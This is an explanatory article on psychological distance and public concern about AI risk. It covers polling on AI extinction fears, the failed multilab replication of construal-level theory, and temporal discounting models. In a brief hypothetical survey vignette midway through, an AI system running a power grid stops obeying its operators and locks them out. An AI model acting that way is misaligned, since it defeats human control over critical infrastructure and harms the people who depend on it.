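# Psychological distance and how people weigh risks from technologies that seem remote

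## What it means for a technological risk to seem remote

People often worry less about a harm that seems far off in time, unlikely, foreign or someone else's problem. Psychologists call this sense of remoteness psychological distance, and researchers have used the idea to study responses to slow or unfamiliar dangers such as climate change. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer case. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll by the American magazine that published it, The Argument. In the poll, 27% of registered voters called human extinction from AI likely, while 6% put AI among their two top issues. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine, attributes the gap to remoteness, arguing that voters see alarming possibilities but the danger stays theoretical until it affects their own lives.

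The explanation is plausible, but it combines several separate claims about how people perceive risk and compares answers to two questions that measure different things.

### Four kinds of distance

The usual definition of psychological distance comes from Trope and Liberman's *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010). They measure distance from the self in the here and now along four dimensions: time, space, social distance, and hypotheticality, meaning how far an event is from being real or likely. *Climate Change From a Distance* traces the underlying idea to earlier work by the psychologist Kurt Lewin, whose field theory explained behaviour partly by the distances people perceive between themselves and other people, events and goals.

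An AI harm can be remote in time, in space, socially or in likelihood. For someone who expects AI to endanger people in 2060, the harm is distant in time. A data centre (a large building full of computers that run AI) is distant in space if it is in another state. Job losses are socially distant when they fall on people in other trades, as when a plumber reads that AI is replacing translators. An outcome that a person thinks improbable is distant in likelihood, even if it would happen next year in her own town.

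Psychological distance is a matter of perception, so two people can read the same forecast and differ on how remote the harm seems. *The effect of psychological distance on intertemporal choice of the reward processing* lists personal experience, cultural background, emotional state and personality among the influences on this perception. Perceived nearness, the opposite of psychological distance, is how soon, close, personal and likely a person thinks a harm is.

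American opinion on data centres partly illustrates the spatial dimension. In a survey that the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) ran in June and July 2026, 61% opposed having a data centre nearby, up 12 points in four months. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years stayed at 39%, with any change within the survey's margin of error. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac University, says in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". By November, data centres were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). However, a nearby data centre poses a different kind of harm from a dangerous AI system, and residents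 who oppose a data centre may be thinking of noise or electricity bills rather than AI.

Trope and Liberman report that the four distances are related in people's minds, and *From the perspective of the Construal Level Theory* describes them as combining into a single overall impression. A risk can still be near on some distances and far on others, as job losses from AI show. Nearly eight in ten US adults expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, according to a Bentley University and Gallup poll reported by Semafor. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% expected fewer job opportunities. These respondents see the harm as likely, fairly soon and in their own country. But a nurse who shares their view may picture the losses among copywriters and call-centre staff, which makes the harm near to her in time, space and likelihood but socially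 distant. A pollster who asked her only how soon the losses would come would record the harm as near.

A longer time horizon can make a harm more remote in time but less remote in likelihood, because the chance that something happens within a thousand years cannot be smaller than the chance that it happens within ten. When the polling firm YouGov asked Americans in April 2023 about human extinction from any cause, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within a decade and 51% within a millennium.

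### Probability, concern and priority

The Argument's 27% measures perceived probability, or how likely people think a harm is. Its 6% measures priority, or how high people rank a risk among the issues they want acted on or vote on. Concern, or how worried people say they are, falls between the two. A risk can rate high on one of these and low on the others. For example, someone may feel sure that a large asteroid will hit the Earth one day, but not worry about it and vote based on pensions instead.

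In that 2023 poll of 1,000 adult citizens, YouGov measured probability and concern separately for nine possible causes of extinction. It put the concern question only to people who had not called the cause impossible. For six of the causes it reported both results:

| Possible cause of human extinction | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
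| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| Global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

Mostly, the more people thought a risk was likely, the more people were concerned about it. The exception is an act of God, which far more people thought likely than thought so of AI, yet slightly fewer were concerned about. Perhaps believers who expect a divine end do not dread it, or see no point in worrying about something nobody can prevent.

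YouGov also found that 30% of adults under 30 thought extinction at least somewhat likely within a decade, compared with 13% of people aged 65 and over. The figures for concern about extinction were 62% and 29%. The age gap is wider for concern in percentage points, at 33 against 17, but the younger group was a little over twice as likely to give either answer. The age figures are therefore weaker evidence than the act of God figures that people's concern diverges from the probability they assign.

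Priority is the hardest of the three to compare across polls because the results depend so much on how many issues respondents may choose. In an October 2026 survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 64% for the war with Iran, according to EconoTimes. In The Argument's poll of voters four months earlier, which let respondents choose only two issues, AI's share was 6%. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that when voters were asked on election day for the single most important issue, about four in ten named the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, which leaves roughly three in ten for everything else. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs,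 & Pollution* (2026) used maxdiff, a method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least important items from short lists. AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in March 2026, though it was climbing faster than any other.

People can rank AI low as a priority and still worry about it. Priorities are relative, so AI can fall in the ranking when a war starts, even if people are as worried about AI as before. Agreement may also lower its rank, because a view that nearly everyone shares doesn't help voters much in choosing between two candidates. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91% of Americans thought it important to set up guardrails for AI, and 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

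News reports often treat estimates of a risk's probability as measures of concern. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, which is an estimate of probability. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appears to describe the same result as fear. Two days later, Landymore (2026) used still stronger language about a Politico poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But people may fear a risk much more or much less than their estimate of its probability would suggest.

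### Two readings of one question

Even a question that asks directly about concern may not measure concern alone. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Nineteen per cent said they were very concerned and 27% said somewhat concerned.

Suppose two people agree that extinction would be the worst thing that could happen, but one puts the chance of AI causing it at one in a thousand and the other at one in three. If they think YouGov is asking how worried they are, given how likely extinction from AI seems to them, the first may answer "not very" and the second "very", so their answers roughly indicate how likely they think it is. If they think YouGov is asking how grave the possibility is, both will answer "very", and the pollster learns nothing about what either of them expects. Respondents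 tend to guess at what a questioner wants to know, so some will probably say "very concerned" simply to register that extinction would be terrible, which would push the reported figure up.

The table above gives some idea of which reading people adopt. Every cause in it ends the human race, so if respondents had judged only how bad that would be, concern should have been about the same in every row. It ranges from 25% to 66%, so probability evidently affects the answers. Probability cannot be the only factor, because then the act of God would have drawn more concern than AI. The answers most likely reflect a mixture of the two, in proportions that cannot be worked out from the percentages.

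YouGov designed the later, smaller poll partly to answer criticism of the first. It dropped a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. It also moved a question about pausing AI development, which had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", from before the extinction question to after it. Again, 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned. This is good evidence that the surrounding questions had not inflated the first figure, but the ambiguity remains because the wording that caused it barely changed.

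The same ambiguity affects YouGov's explanation of another result. Before being asked about particular causes, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction, but 66% were later concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons alone. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that contains it. The label fits only if people were reporting how probable they thought extinction was when they said how concerned they were.

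Asking separately about worry and likelihood avoids much of this ambiguity. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, did so in an April 2023 poll of 2,444 US adults, which asked how worried they were and how likely they thought extinction was within 10 and within 50 years. Many pollsters still ask a single question. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". That wording has the same double meaning as YouGov's but describes a milder outcome, since humanity could survive the threat. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the difference between this 73% and the 46% from 2023 as a trend.

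### The nearness claim

Jain's account of the puzzle has a second half, which is that opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. Combined with the idea that new AI systems bring the danger home, it gives an argument in four steps, the nearness claim:

1. People see the harms of AI as remote.
2. Remoteness lowers their concern.
3. Capability demonstrations, meaning public events such as a model release that show what the technology can now do, make the harms seem nearer.
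4. Concern therefore rises after demonstrations.

People may not see AI's harms as remote. Most Americans already expect AI to cause job losses within ten years, so those losses could seem remote to them only if they expect other people to bear them.

Remoteness may also affect concern less than the claim implies. In YouGov's poll, 43% were concerned about human extinction but only 18% thought it likely within a decade, so at least a quarter of the sample worried about something they did not expect soon. They might have worried more if they had expected it sooner. Familiarity with the technology was associated with greater concern. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the users were not simply more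 anxious about everything. But adults under 30 were also twice as concerned about AI as those over 65, and if young people use these tools more, age could explain much of the pattern.

A demonstration can make a technology seem nearer without making its harms seem nearer. Someone who watches a new model write a working program may think about her homework or her job rather than catastrophe. Jain's comparison is with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Polls taken beforehand gave little indication of how sharply opinion would turn against the Republicans once it happened. But in that case the thing people objected to had already happened, while a model release is at most a sign that harm may come.

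Finally, concern about a technology can rise for reasons other than how near it seems. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same AI releases, so demonstrations alone do not explain why concern rose in only one group. The two groups may have heard different things about the releases or taken cues from different politicians.

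There are three rival explanations for why people worry less about risks that seem remote. Construal-level theory holds that people think about distant things more abstractly and judge them differently as a result. Temporal discounting means giving a harm less weight the later it comes. Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a harm that has never happened has no examples. The three explanations lead to different predictions about a disaster forecast for 2060. If abstraction keeps concern low, a concrete description should raise it even if the date stays the same. If discounting keeps it low, moving the forecast to 2030 should raise it. If a lack of examples keeps it low, a memorable incident of a similar kind should raise it, whatever the date.

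## Distance and abstract thinking: construal-level theory and its replications

Abstract thinking can explain low concern about a disaster in 2060 only if distance makes people think abstractly. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, the psychologists who developed construal-level theory, first claimed that distance in time has this effect, and later extended the claim to space, social distance and likelihood.

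*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) explains the theory with the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the value of celebrating a couple's love. The day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get from her hotel to the ceremony. In the theory's terms, her construal level has fallen from high (the event's general features) to low (its particular details).

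*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary by defenders of the theory, explains this by pointing out that general features change less with distance than details do. A year ahead, the guest cannot know whether it will rain or which buses will run, but she can be fairly sure what the wedding is for. So someone planning for a distant event does well to think about the parts that will still be true when it arrives.

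The purpose of an action is more abstract than the steps that carry it out, so distance should shift attention from the steps to the purpose. People deciding about something distant should therefore give less weight to feasibility (how easy it is to do) and more to desirability (how good the result would be). For example, a researcher invited to speak next year may consider whether the audience is worth meeting, but if the talk is tomorrow, she may consider whether she can have slides ready in time.

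The theory thus claims that distance makes thinking more abstract, which Calderon and colleagues call the direct effect, and that abstraction then changes judgments and behaviour. Either claim could be true without the other. Psychologists have reported many of these downstream effects, for example on how well people expect to perform a task and how many hours they would volunteer. Lower concern about a remote risk would also be a downstream effect.

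### Locking a door next year

Researchers most often measure abstraction with the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 everyday actions and offers two descriptions of each, a concrete one of how people do it and an abstract one of why. For locking a door, the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". A person's score is the number of abstract descriptions they pick.

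Liberman and Trope used the 25-item Behavior Identification Form in the first study of their 1998 paper on near and distant decisions. According to Calderon and colleagues, who worked from the original materials, 32 people answered 19 of the items. Liberman and Trope had dropped the other six, including joining the army and chopping down a tree, as a poor fit for their participants. Some participants imagined doing the actions tomorrow and others next year. The next-year group chose abstract descriptions considerably more often.

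Fujita, Henderson and colleagues (2006), in *Spatial Distance and Mental Construal of Social Events*, applied the same method to physical distance. In their first study, 68 students at a New York university imagined having moved to a new apartment, either just outside New York, under three miles away, or just outside Los Angeles, over 3,000 miles away. They then chose descriptions for 13 actions they might perform there. The distant group again chose more abstract descriptions. In a second experiment, people also used more abstract language to recall events they believed had happened far away.

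Neither experiment involved a danger, so the theory's prediction for a remote risk must come from its general principles. That prediction is less simple than the nearness claim suggests.

### One blackout, two dates

In a hypothetical experiment, two groups of people read about an AI system running a regional power grid that stops obeying its operators, and a city loses electricity for a month. The texts differ only in when experts expect this to happen, which is 2027 for one group and 2060 for the other.

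According to construal-level theory, a reader of the 2027 version thinks concretely. She pictures a dark stairwell and insulin going warm in the fridge, and she wonders how the system would lock its operators out and whether someone could pull a plug. A reader of the 2060 version thinks more abstractly, of a society losing control of machines it depends on. If vivid details increase fear, the 2060 version should frighten people less. Jain used similar reasoning when he explained The Argument's poll by saying that the danger stays theoretical.

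But abstract thinking also draws people's attention to principles and stakes. Someone thinking about who ought to control essential machines may take the matter more seriously, and imagine a worse disaster, than someone thinking about her fridge. Liberman, Sagristano and Trope, in *The effect of temporal distance on level of mental construal*, found that people expected good and bad experiences in the distant future to be more extreme and less variable than those in the near future.

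The same applies to remedies. Suppose a pollster asks both groups whether a rule should require every grid to keep manual controls. Readers of the 2027 version should give more weight to feasibility, since the controls would be expensive and awkward to fit, while readers of the 2060 version should give more weight to the rule's purpose. So the theory predicts more support for the rule among people who see the danger as remote.

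A general question about concern mixes these effects, and the theory does not specify how strong each one is, so it would fit a poll that found less concern about the 2060 blackout or one that found more. A better test would ask people separately how much they dread the blackout and how important they consider the issue as a matter of principle. If the theory is right, dread should fall as the date moves further away, while importance should hold steady or rise.

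Experiments on moral judgment offer mixed evidence on whether abstract thinking gives principles more weight. In 2008 Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported that people judged wrongdoing more harshly, and good deeds more favourably, when the acts were distant. In 2012 Gong and Medin reported the opposite. Žeželj and Jokić (2014) ran four larger experiments to resolve the conflict, described in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*. They found no systematic effect of distance in time, although social distance had the effect Eyal and colleagues had reported. When people were prompted to think concretely, by answering questions about how, or abstractly, by answering questions about why, the concrete thinkers judged more harshly, which is the opposite of what should happen if abstract thinking gives principles more weight.

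### The multilab replication

Both predictions about the blackout depend on distance making people think more abstractly. Calderon and colleagues tested only that step, in a registered report, which means that reviewers assessed the methods before anyone collected data. Between July 2023 and October 2024, 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions collected usable answers from 11,775 people, mostly women and mostly around 20 years old.

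Each participant took part in one of four experiments and randomly received either the near or the distant version. The experiment on time repeated Liberman and Trope's 19 items with "tomorrow" and "next year". The experiment on space reused the new apartment scenario but replaced New York and Los Angeles with local cities. In Gothenburg, for instance, participants imagined living either just outside the city or more than 1,200 km away near Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden.

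Calderon and colleagues found no suitable earlier experiment on social distance or likelihood, so they designed new ones on the same pattern. For social distance, participants described the actions of an imaginary person. A 24-year-old British woman might read about Hannah, who is 26 and shares several of her interests, or about Paul, who is 44 and shares none. For likelihood, participants imagined helping a friend who would move house only if he got a job. The friend put his chances of getting it at either 95% or 5%.

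If anything, the selection of studies favoured the theory. The team excluded experiments that others had already failed to replicate and those whose original results were not statistically significant. It also tested five measures of abstraction and kept the Behavior Identification Form, the only one whose scores changed as expected when people were told to think abstractly or concretely. Liberman herself advised the team to leave out measures based on visual perception.

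Psychologists usually report the size of such effects as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary:

*d* = (average of distant group − average of near group) ÷ standard deviation

In the time experiment, participants chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow. The standard deviation was about 4, so the effect size, *d*, is 0.32 ÷ 4, or 0.08. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Liberman and Trope's original result was 0.92. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.92 puts the average person in the distant group above about 82% of the near group. An effect of 0.08 puts that person above 53%, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

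| Distance | Near and distant versions | Abstract choices, near | Abstract choices, distant | *d* | Original *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow / next year | 9.09 of 19 | 9.41 of 19 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Space | Local city / distant city | 8.31 of 13 | 8.41 of 13 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Social | Similar / dissimilar person | 10.60 of 25 | 9.28 of 25 | −0.27 | No direct original |
| Likelihood | 95% / 5% chance | 4.53 of 9 | 4.62 of 9 | 0.03 | No direct original |

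Only the effect of time was both in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.003 to 0.16, so it barely excluded zero. The effect also varied across the 19 actions, with five clearly showing it and another five clearly showing the reverse. Each experiment was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.2 if there was one.

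A fault in the questionnaire produced the apparent refutation for social distance, in which people described the dissimilar person's actions *less* abstractly. Many of the questionnaire's abstract descriptions are also more flattering. For example, resisting temptation is either "saying no" or "showing moral courage". A reviewer had pointed out this confound between abstraction and valence (how positive something sounds), and Calderon and colleagues confirmed it by having about 600 people rate the descriptions. Participants apparently gave Hannah the flattering descriptions because she was like them, and those happened to be the abstract ones. After the team adjusted for valence, the effect of social distance nearly vanished, at 0.006, while the effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12.

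A separate doubt is whether the four distances share a common basis. *Temporal, but neither social nor hypothetical, distance maps onto spatial distance* retests a 2007 finding by Bar-Anan and colleagues that supported this idea, and confirms the link to spatial distance for time but not for social or hypothetical distance. If that is right, evidence about harms in the distant future may be little help in understanding harms that seem unlikely or that fall on other people.

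### How a small effect came to look large

Before the multilab study, the published evidence looked strong. In *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction* (2015), Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues combined 310 results from 125 studies and found that psychological distance had medium-sized effects on both abstraction and downstream judgments and behaviour. For distance in time, the effect on abstraction was roughly *d* = 0.5. They also found some signs that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished.

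Small samples and selective publication can together produce a literature like this from a very small effect. In a study of 32 people split into two equal groups, a difference is statistically significant by the usual test only if *d* is above about 0.72. If the true effect is 0.08, nearly every study of that size will miss it, and one that does reach significance in the predicted direction will overstate it at least ninefold. If journals then publish mainly the significant results, most published effects will be large. The typical earlier study of distance and abstraction had about 70 participants. Calderon and colleagues calculated that a study would need 4,927 to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of time that they found.

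There had been signs that the effect might be small or absent. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood's *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* lists earlier experiments that used the Behavior Identification Form. By far the largest, which had 897 participants and was never published, found that thinking about the more distant future made people think slightly *less* abstractly. In a 2022 blog post, *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*, Schimmack analysed 3,970 test statistics from 200 articles on the subject and estimated that only 14% of the tests these researchers ran should have come out significant. The estimate is rough because his sample included many tests unrelated to the theory's main claims, but he used it to predict, before the multilab result, that any effect would fall below 0.2. Maier and colleagues later reanalysed Soderberg's data with newer corrections for selective publication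 and estimated that the direct effect was near zero.

One questionnaire cannot represent a whole theory, but a different project sampled the literature more widely. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference talk given in Budapest, reported repeating 20 randomly selected published studies, with samples 2.5 times the original size and 6,513 participants in all. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate. The average effect was below *r* = 0.10, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.2. With about 326 people per study on average, the audit could easily have missed effects as small as the multilab one. But its results make it hard to argue that the multilab team was unlucky in the studies it chose.

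### The case for the defence

The defenders' commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, argues that the multilab study was not a fair test. Its first objection is that many participants were inattentive and some answered in a language that was not their own. The team's figures give this some support. In the time experiment, 21.5% of participants could not correctly say afterwards when the actions were supposed to take place, and people who had not taken in the words "next year" were unlikely to respond to them.

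The commentary also describes the manipulations of distance as confusing, weak or confounded with valence. Hannah and Paul are a clear case of confounding with valence. The time experiment illustrates the weakness, since it only added "tomorrow" or "next year" to a list of chores. Brushing one's teeth next year is much like brushing them tomorrow, and a hurried participant might picture neither. The defenders also say that some translations failed to preserve the intent of the materials. This is plausible, because the questionnaire depends on the difference between "chewing and swallowing" and "getting nutrition", and people answered it in 15 languages.

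Calderon's team checked whether people perceived the distances. Participants rated next year as much more distant than tomorrow (*d* = 0.98), and the differences for the other three distances were larger. The defenders reply that these checks did not test the actual manipulations, because each participant read an explanation of closeness and distance and then rated the distance used in an experiment she had *not* taken part in. People who call next year distant when asked about it may not feel any distance while filling in the form.

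The defenders also reanalysed some of the multilab data and ran a new replication, and both showed an effect of time on abstraction. They cite other recent experiments with large samples and analysis plans registered in advance as further evidence.

Sánchez and colleagues, for example, brought 520 students at the University of California, Davis, into a laboratory and had each one select the date either one day or one year ahead. The students then spent a minute imagining their lives at that time before answering the questionnaire. After excluding those who entered the wrong date or later misremembered the time frame, along with a few others, the researchers had 485 students. Those who had imagined a year ahead chose 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25 on average, compared with 12.60 for those who had imagined the next day. The difference is a *d* of 0.28, over three times the multilab figure,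 which suggests that researchers using a careful procedure may find an effect they would largely miss with a hasty one.

Readers can check some of these objections against the multilab report. When Calderon and colleagues excluded everyone who had failed the comprehension question, the effect of time stayed at 0.08, though its confidence interval now just included zero. Inattention can also explain little of the drop from the original effect of 0.92. If a fifth of participants ignored the instructions entirely and the rest responded normally, an effect of 0.10 would shrink to 0.08. For inattention to shrink 0.92 to 0.08, about nine in ten participants would have had to ignore the instructions.

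The effects also did not differ noticeably between languages, countries, or online and laboratory participants. Results varied between laboratories no more than chance would produce. If weak manipulations were to blame, laboratories where people rated the distances as further apart should have found larger effects on abstraction, but they did not. These comparisons would not, for example, detect the influence of second-language speakers scattered across many laboratories, and they cannot replace a test in which participants stop and imagine the year ahead.

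For distance in time, Sánchez and colleagues' confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.46 and the multilab study's from just above zero to 0.16, so a true effect between 0.10 and 0.16 would be compatible with both. The defenders can fairly say that distance in time makes people think a little more abstractly. But their reanalysis and new replication both concern time, and neither provides a positive result for space, social distance or likelihood. Their criticisms of the multilab procedure also do not explain the audit's 19 failures.

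Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, objects to treating the result as a verdict of success or failure and asks how psychologists should revise a theory as evidence accumulates. The theory covers more than the multilab study measured. The Behavior Identification Form measures only whether people think of actions in terms of why or how they are done, but Liberman and colleagues had also found, for example, that people sort objects into broader categories when they imagine using them in the distant future. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite research suggesting that a modified questionnaire may produce larger and more reliable effects of time. A revised theory would need to predict where those effects appear and how large they are.

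### What remains of the explanation

Suppose distance from the 2060 blackout raises abstraction by *a* standard deviations, and each standard deviation of abstraction lowers concern by *b* standard deviations. Distance then lowers concern by *a* × *b* through abstraction. With Sánchez and colleagues' figure of 0.28 for *a* and a generous guess of 0.5 for *b*, the reduction is 0.14 of a standard deviation, which is less than a small effect. With the multilab figure of 0.08 for *a*, it is 0.04. If abstraction also makes the stakes seem higher, *b* may be smaller than 0.5 or even negative, meaning that abstraction raises concern.

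These experiments compared tomorrow with next year. A gap of several decades might change people's thinking more, but nobody in the multilab study tested one. If larger gaps mattered that much, though, we would expect some sign of it in the laboratories where the distances felt greatest to participants.

Remoteness may still affect how much people worry about a risk, even when they don't think about it abstractly. *Emotional Appraisal, Psychological Distance and Construal Level* (2023) argues that distance and construal level are partly separate and can affect emotion differently. A woman of 50 could picture the 2060 blackout in detail and still worry less about it because she will be 84 by then, because engineers have more than three decades to prevent it, or because she gives later harms less weight, as theories of discounting suppose.

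Calderon and colleagues also question how abstraction could produce the much larger downstream effects that Soderberg and colleagues reported if distance barely changes how abstractly people think. Either selective publication inflated those effects too, or distance affects judgment in some other way. The nearness claim could still hold in the second case, since it requires only that remoteness lowers concern. But if an experiment that draws on the theory finds that an earlier AI timeline makes people more worried, that alone would not show that they were thinking less abstractly.

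## How delay lowers the weight of a harm

If people discount later harms, they may worry less about a harm far in the future, no matter how concretely they picture it. Unlike construal-level theory, temporal discounting has formulas that researchers can use to estimate how much concern should change when the predicted date of a harm changes.

### Three formulas for delay

Take an outcome of size *A* that arrives after a delay of *D* years, and let *V* be the value a person puts on it today. The outcome's weight is *V* ÷ *A*, which is 1 if delay makes no difference to her. The oldest of the standard formulas is exponential:

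*V* = *A* · e^(−*rD*)

Someone with a discount rate *r* of 0.05 takes about 5% off a harm's weight for each extra year of delay, whether it is the next year or the fiftieth. In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a model in which this rate is constant. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, attribute the model's success to its simplicity and its similarity to compound interest rather than to any evidence about how people choose.

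The evidence, when it came, was against a constant rate. In 1981 Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want in a month, a year or ten years in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which imply yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. A hyperbolic formula fits such answers better:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

A person with a larger *k* discounts delayed harms more steeply, but each extra year of delay reduces a harm's weight by a smaller percentage than the year before.

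The hyperbolic formula also accounts for preference reversal. Many people would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow, yet would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. With *k* at 0.2 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth about $92 today, which is less than the immediate $100. When the delays are 30 and 31 days, the $100 is worth $14.29 today and the $110 is worth $15.28, so the larger sum is preferred. Under the exponential formula, an extra day's wait reduces a sum's value by the same proportion whenever it occurs, so preferences should not reverse.

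The quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta formula puts all of the extra impatience into the present moment:

*V* = *A* if the outcome is immediate, and *V* = *βδ*^*D* · *A* if it comes later

The factor *δ* works like a constant discount rate. The factor *β*, which is below 1, reduces the weight of every future outcome by the same proportion. The resulting extra weight on the present is called present bias.

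Discount rates may not keep falling over the longer delays that matter for most forecasts of disaster. When Frederick and colleagues compared estimates across studies, the decline disappeared once they left out studies with delays of a year or less. They also describe work by Daniel Read, who found that people discounted less over a two-year wait than over the three eight-month waits that make it up combined, while the rates for those three were about equal. On his account, people discount more when they consider a stretch of time in pieces. If so, moving the forecast date of a disaster closer in several small revisions might raise concern more than a single large revision would.

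### A forecast that moves from 20 years to 5

Suppose experts expected an AI system to cause a disaster in 20 years and now expect it in 5, but still think it is just as likely and just as bad. The table gives the weight of the disaster at several delays, using *r* = 0.05, *k* = 0.25, *β* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.951, which matches a yearly rate of 5%.

| Delay | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Quasi-hyperbolic |
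|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 25 years | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 20 years | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 5 years | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 1 year | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the exponential formula, the weight slightly more than doubles, from 0.37 to 0.78. Under the hyperbolic formula, it increases by a factor of 2.7, from 0.17 to 0.44. If concern follows weight, people who hear the new date should worry considerably more.

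Present bias adds nothing to the proportional rise. Both dates lie in the future, so *β* applies to both and cancels:

*βδ*^5 ÷ *βδ*^20 = *δ*^(−15) ≈ 2.1

While the harm is still in the future, bringing it a year closer raises the quasi-hyperbolic weight by the same proportion as the exponential weight, whatever the value of *β*. The two differ only in the last year before the disaster, when the quasi-hyperbolic weight rises by half, from 0.67 to 1, while the exponential weight rises by about 5%. So if present bias is the reason people worry little about AI, a model release that brings the forecasts closer should not cause a sudden surge of worry, but the arrival of the harm should. But the formula does not specify how long the present lasts, and a respondent who counts the next few years as "now" would show the jump earlier.

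Present bias should matter more for what people are willing to do. A safety measure costs money today, which people weigh in full, while *β* reduces the weight of the later harm it prevents. If the payment is due next year instead, *β* reduces the weight of the cost as well. People with a strong present bias should therefore favour safety rules that start next year over rules that start now, and when next year comes they may want to wait again. Polls would then show that people are concerned about the harm but give it low priority.

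Surveys could also test whether people follow the exponential or the hyperbolic formula by moving a forecast harm 15 years closer from different starting distances. Moving it from 40 years away to 25 should multiply its weight by 2.1 under the exponential formula, the same as moving it from 20 to 5, but by only 1.5 under the hyperbolic one. A five-point scale from "not at all worried" to "very worried" is too crude for this, since nobody knows whether "very" means twice as worried as "somewhat". Researchers would need to ask people about a trade-off, such as how many lives saved later would be worth one saved now.

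### Uncertainty and other people

A person may give a later harm less weight for reasons other than the delay itself, such as doubt that it will happen. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" only for preferring to have well-being sooner. Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, also distinguishes discounting one's own future well-being from discounting that of people who will be alive later. Pure time preference means caring less about a harm only because it is later. Whether anyone can justify it is a separate, ethical question.

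Doubt that a harm will happen can lower its weight in almost the same way as pure time preference. A man might not discount at all, but think each year brings a 5% chance that engineers will find a way to avert the disaster. He would then put the chance that it still happens at 0.77 (0.95^5) if it is 5 years off, and 0.36 (0.95^20) if it is 20 years off. These numbers nearly match the exponential column, so a pollster who recorded only his worry could not tell him from a discounter.

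Delay also changes who suffers. A 75-year-old woman may well be affected by a disaster in 5 years, but one in 20 years will probably happen to other people. Researchers who study discounting try to control for this by telling respondents what will happen and to whom, but respondents do not always accept these assumptions.

### Lives now and lives later

For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone in 1990 and 1991. An interviewer described two pollution programmes with the same cost, one that would save 100 lives now and one that would save, for example, 200 lives in 25 years, and asked which the government should choose. A second question changed the numbers to narrow down the rate at which each person discounted future lives.

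For the median respondent, one life saved today was worth 2.3 lives saved in 5 years, 6 in 25 years and about 45 in a century. The implied yearly discount rate fell from 17% at 5 years to 4% at 100. Putting the medians into the hyperbolic formula gives a *k* between 0.20 and 0.26 for every delay up to 50 years, so the 0.25 in the example above is realistic for this kind of question. Forty-seven per cent of respondents preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 in a hundred years, while roughly one in ten chose the later programme even when it saved fewer lives.

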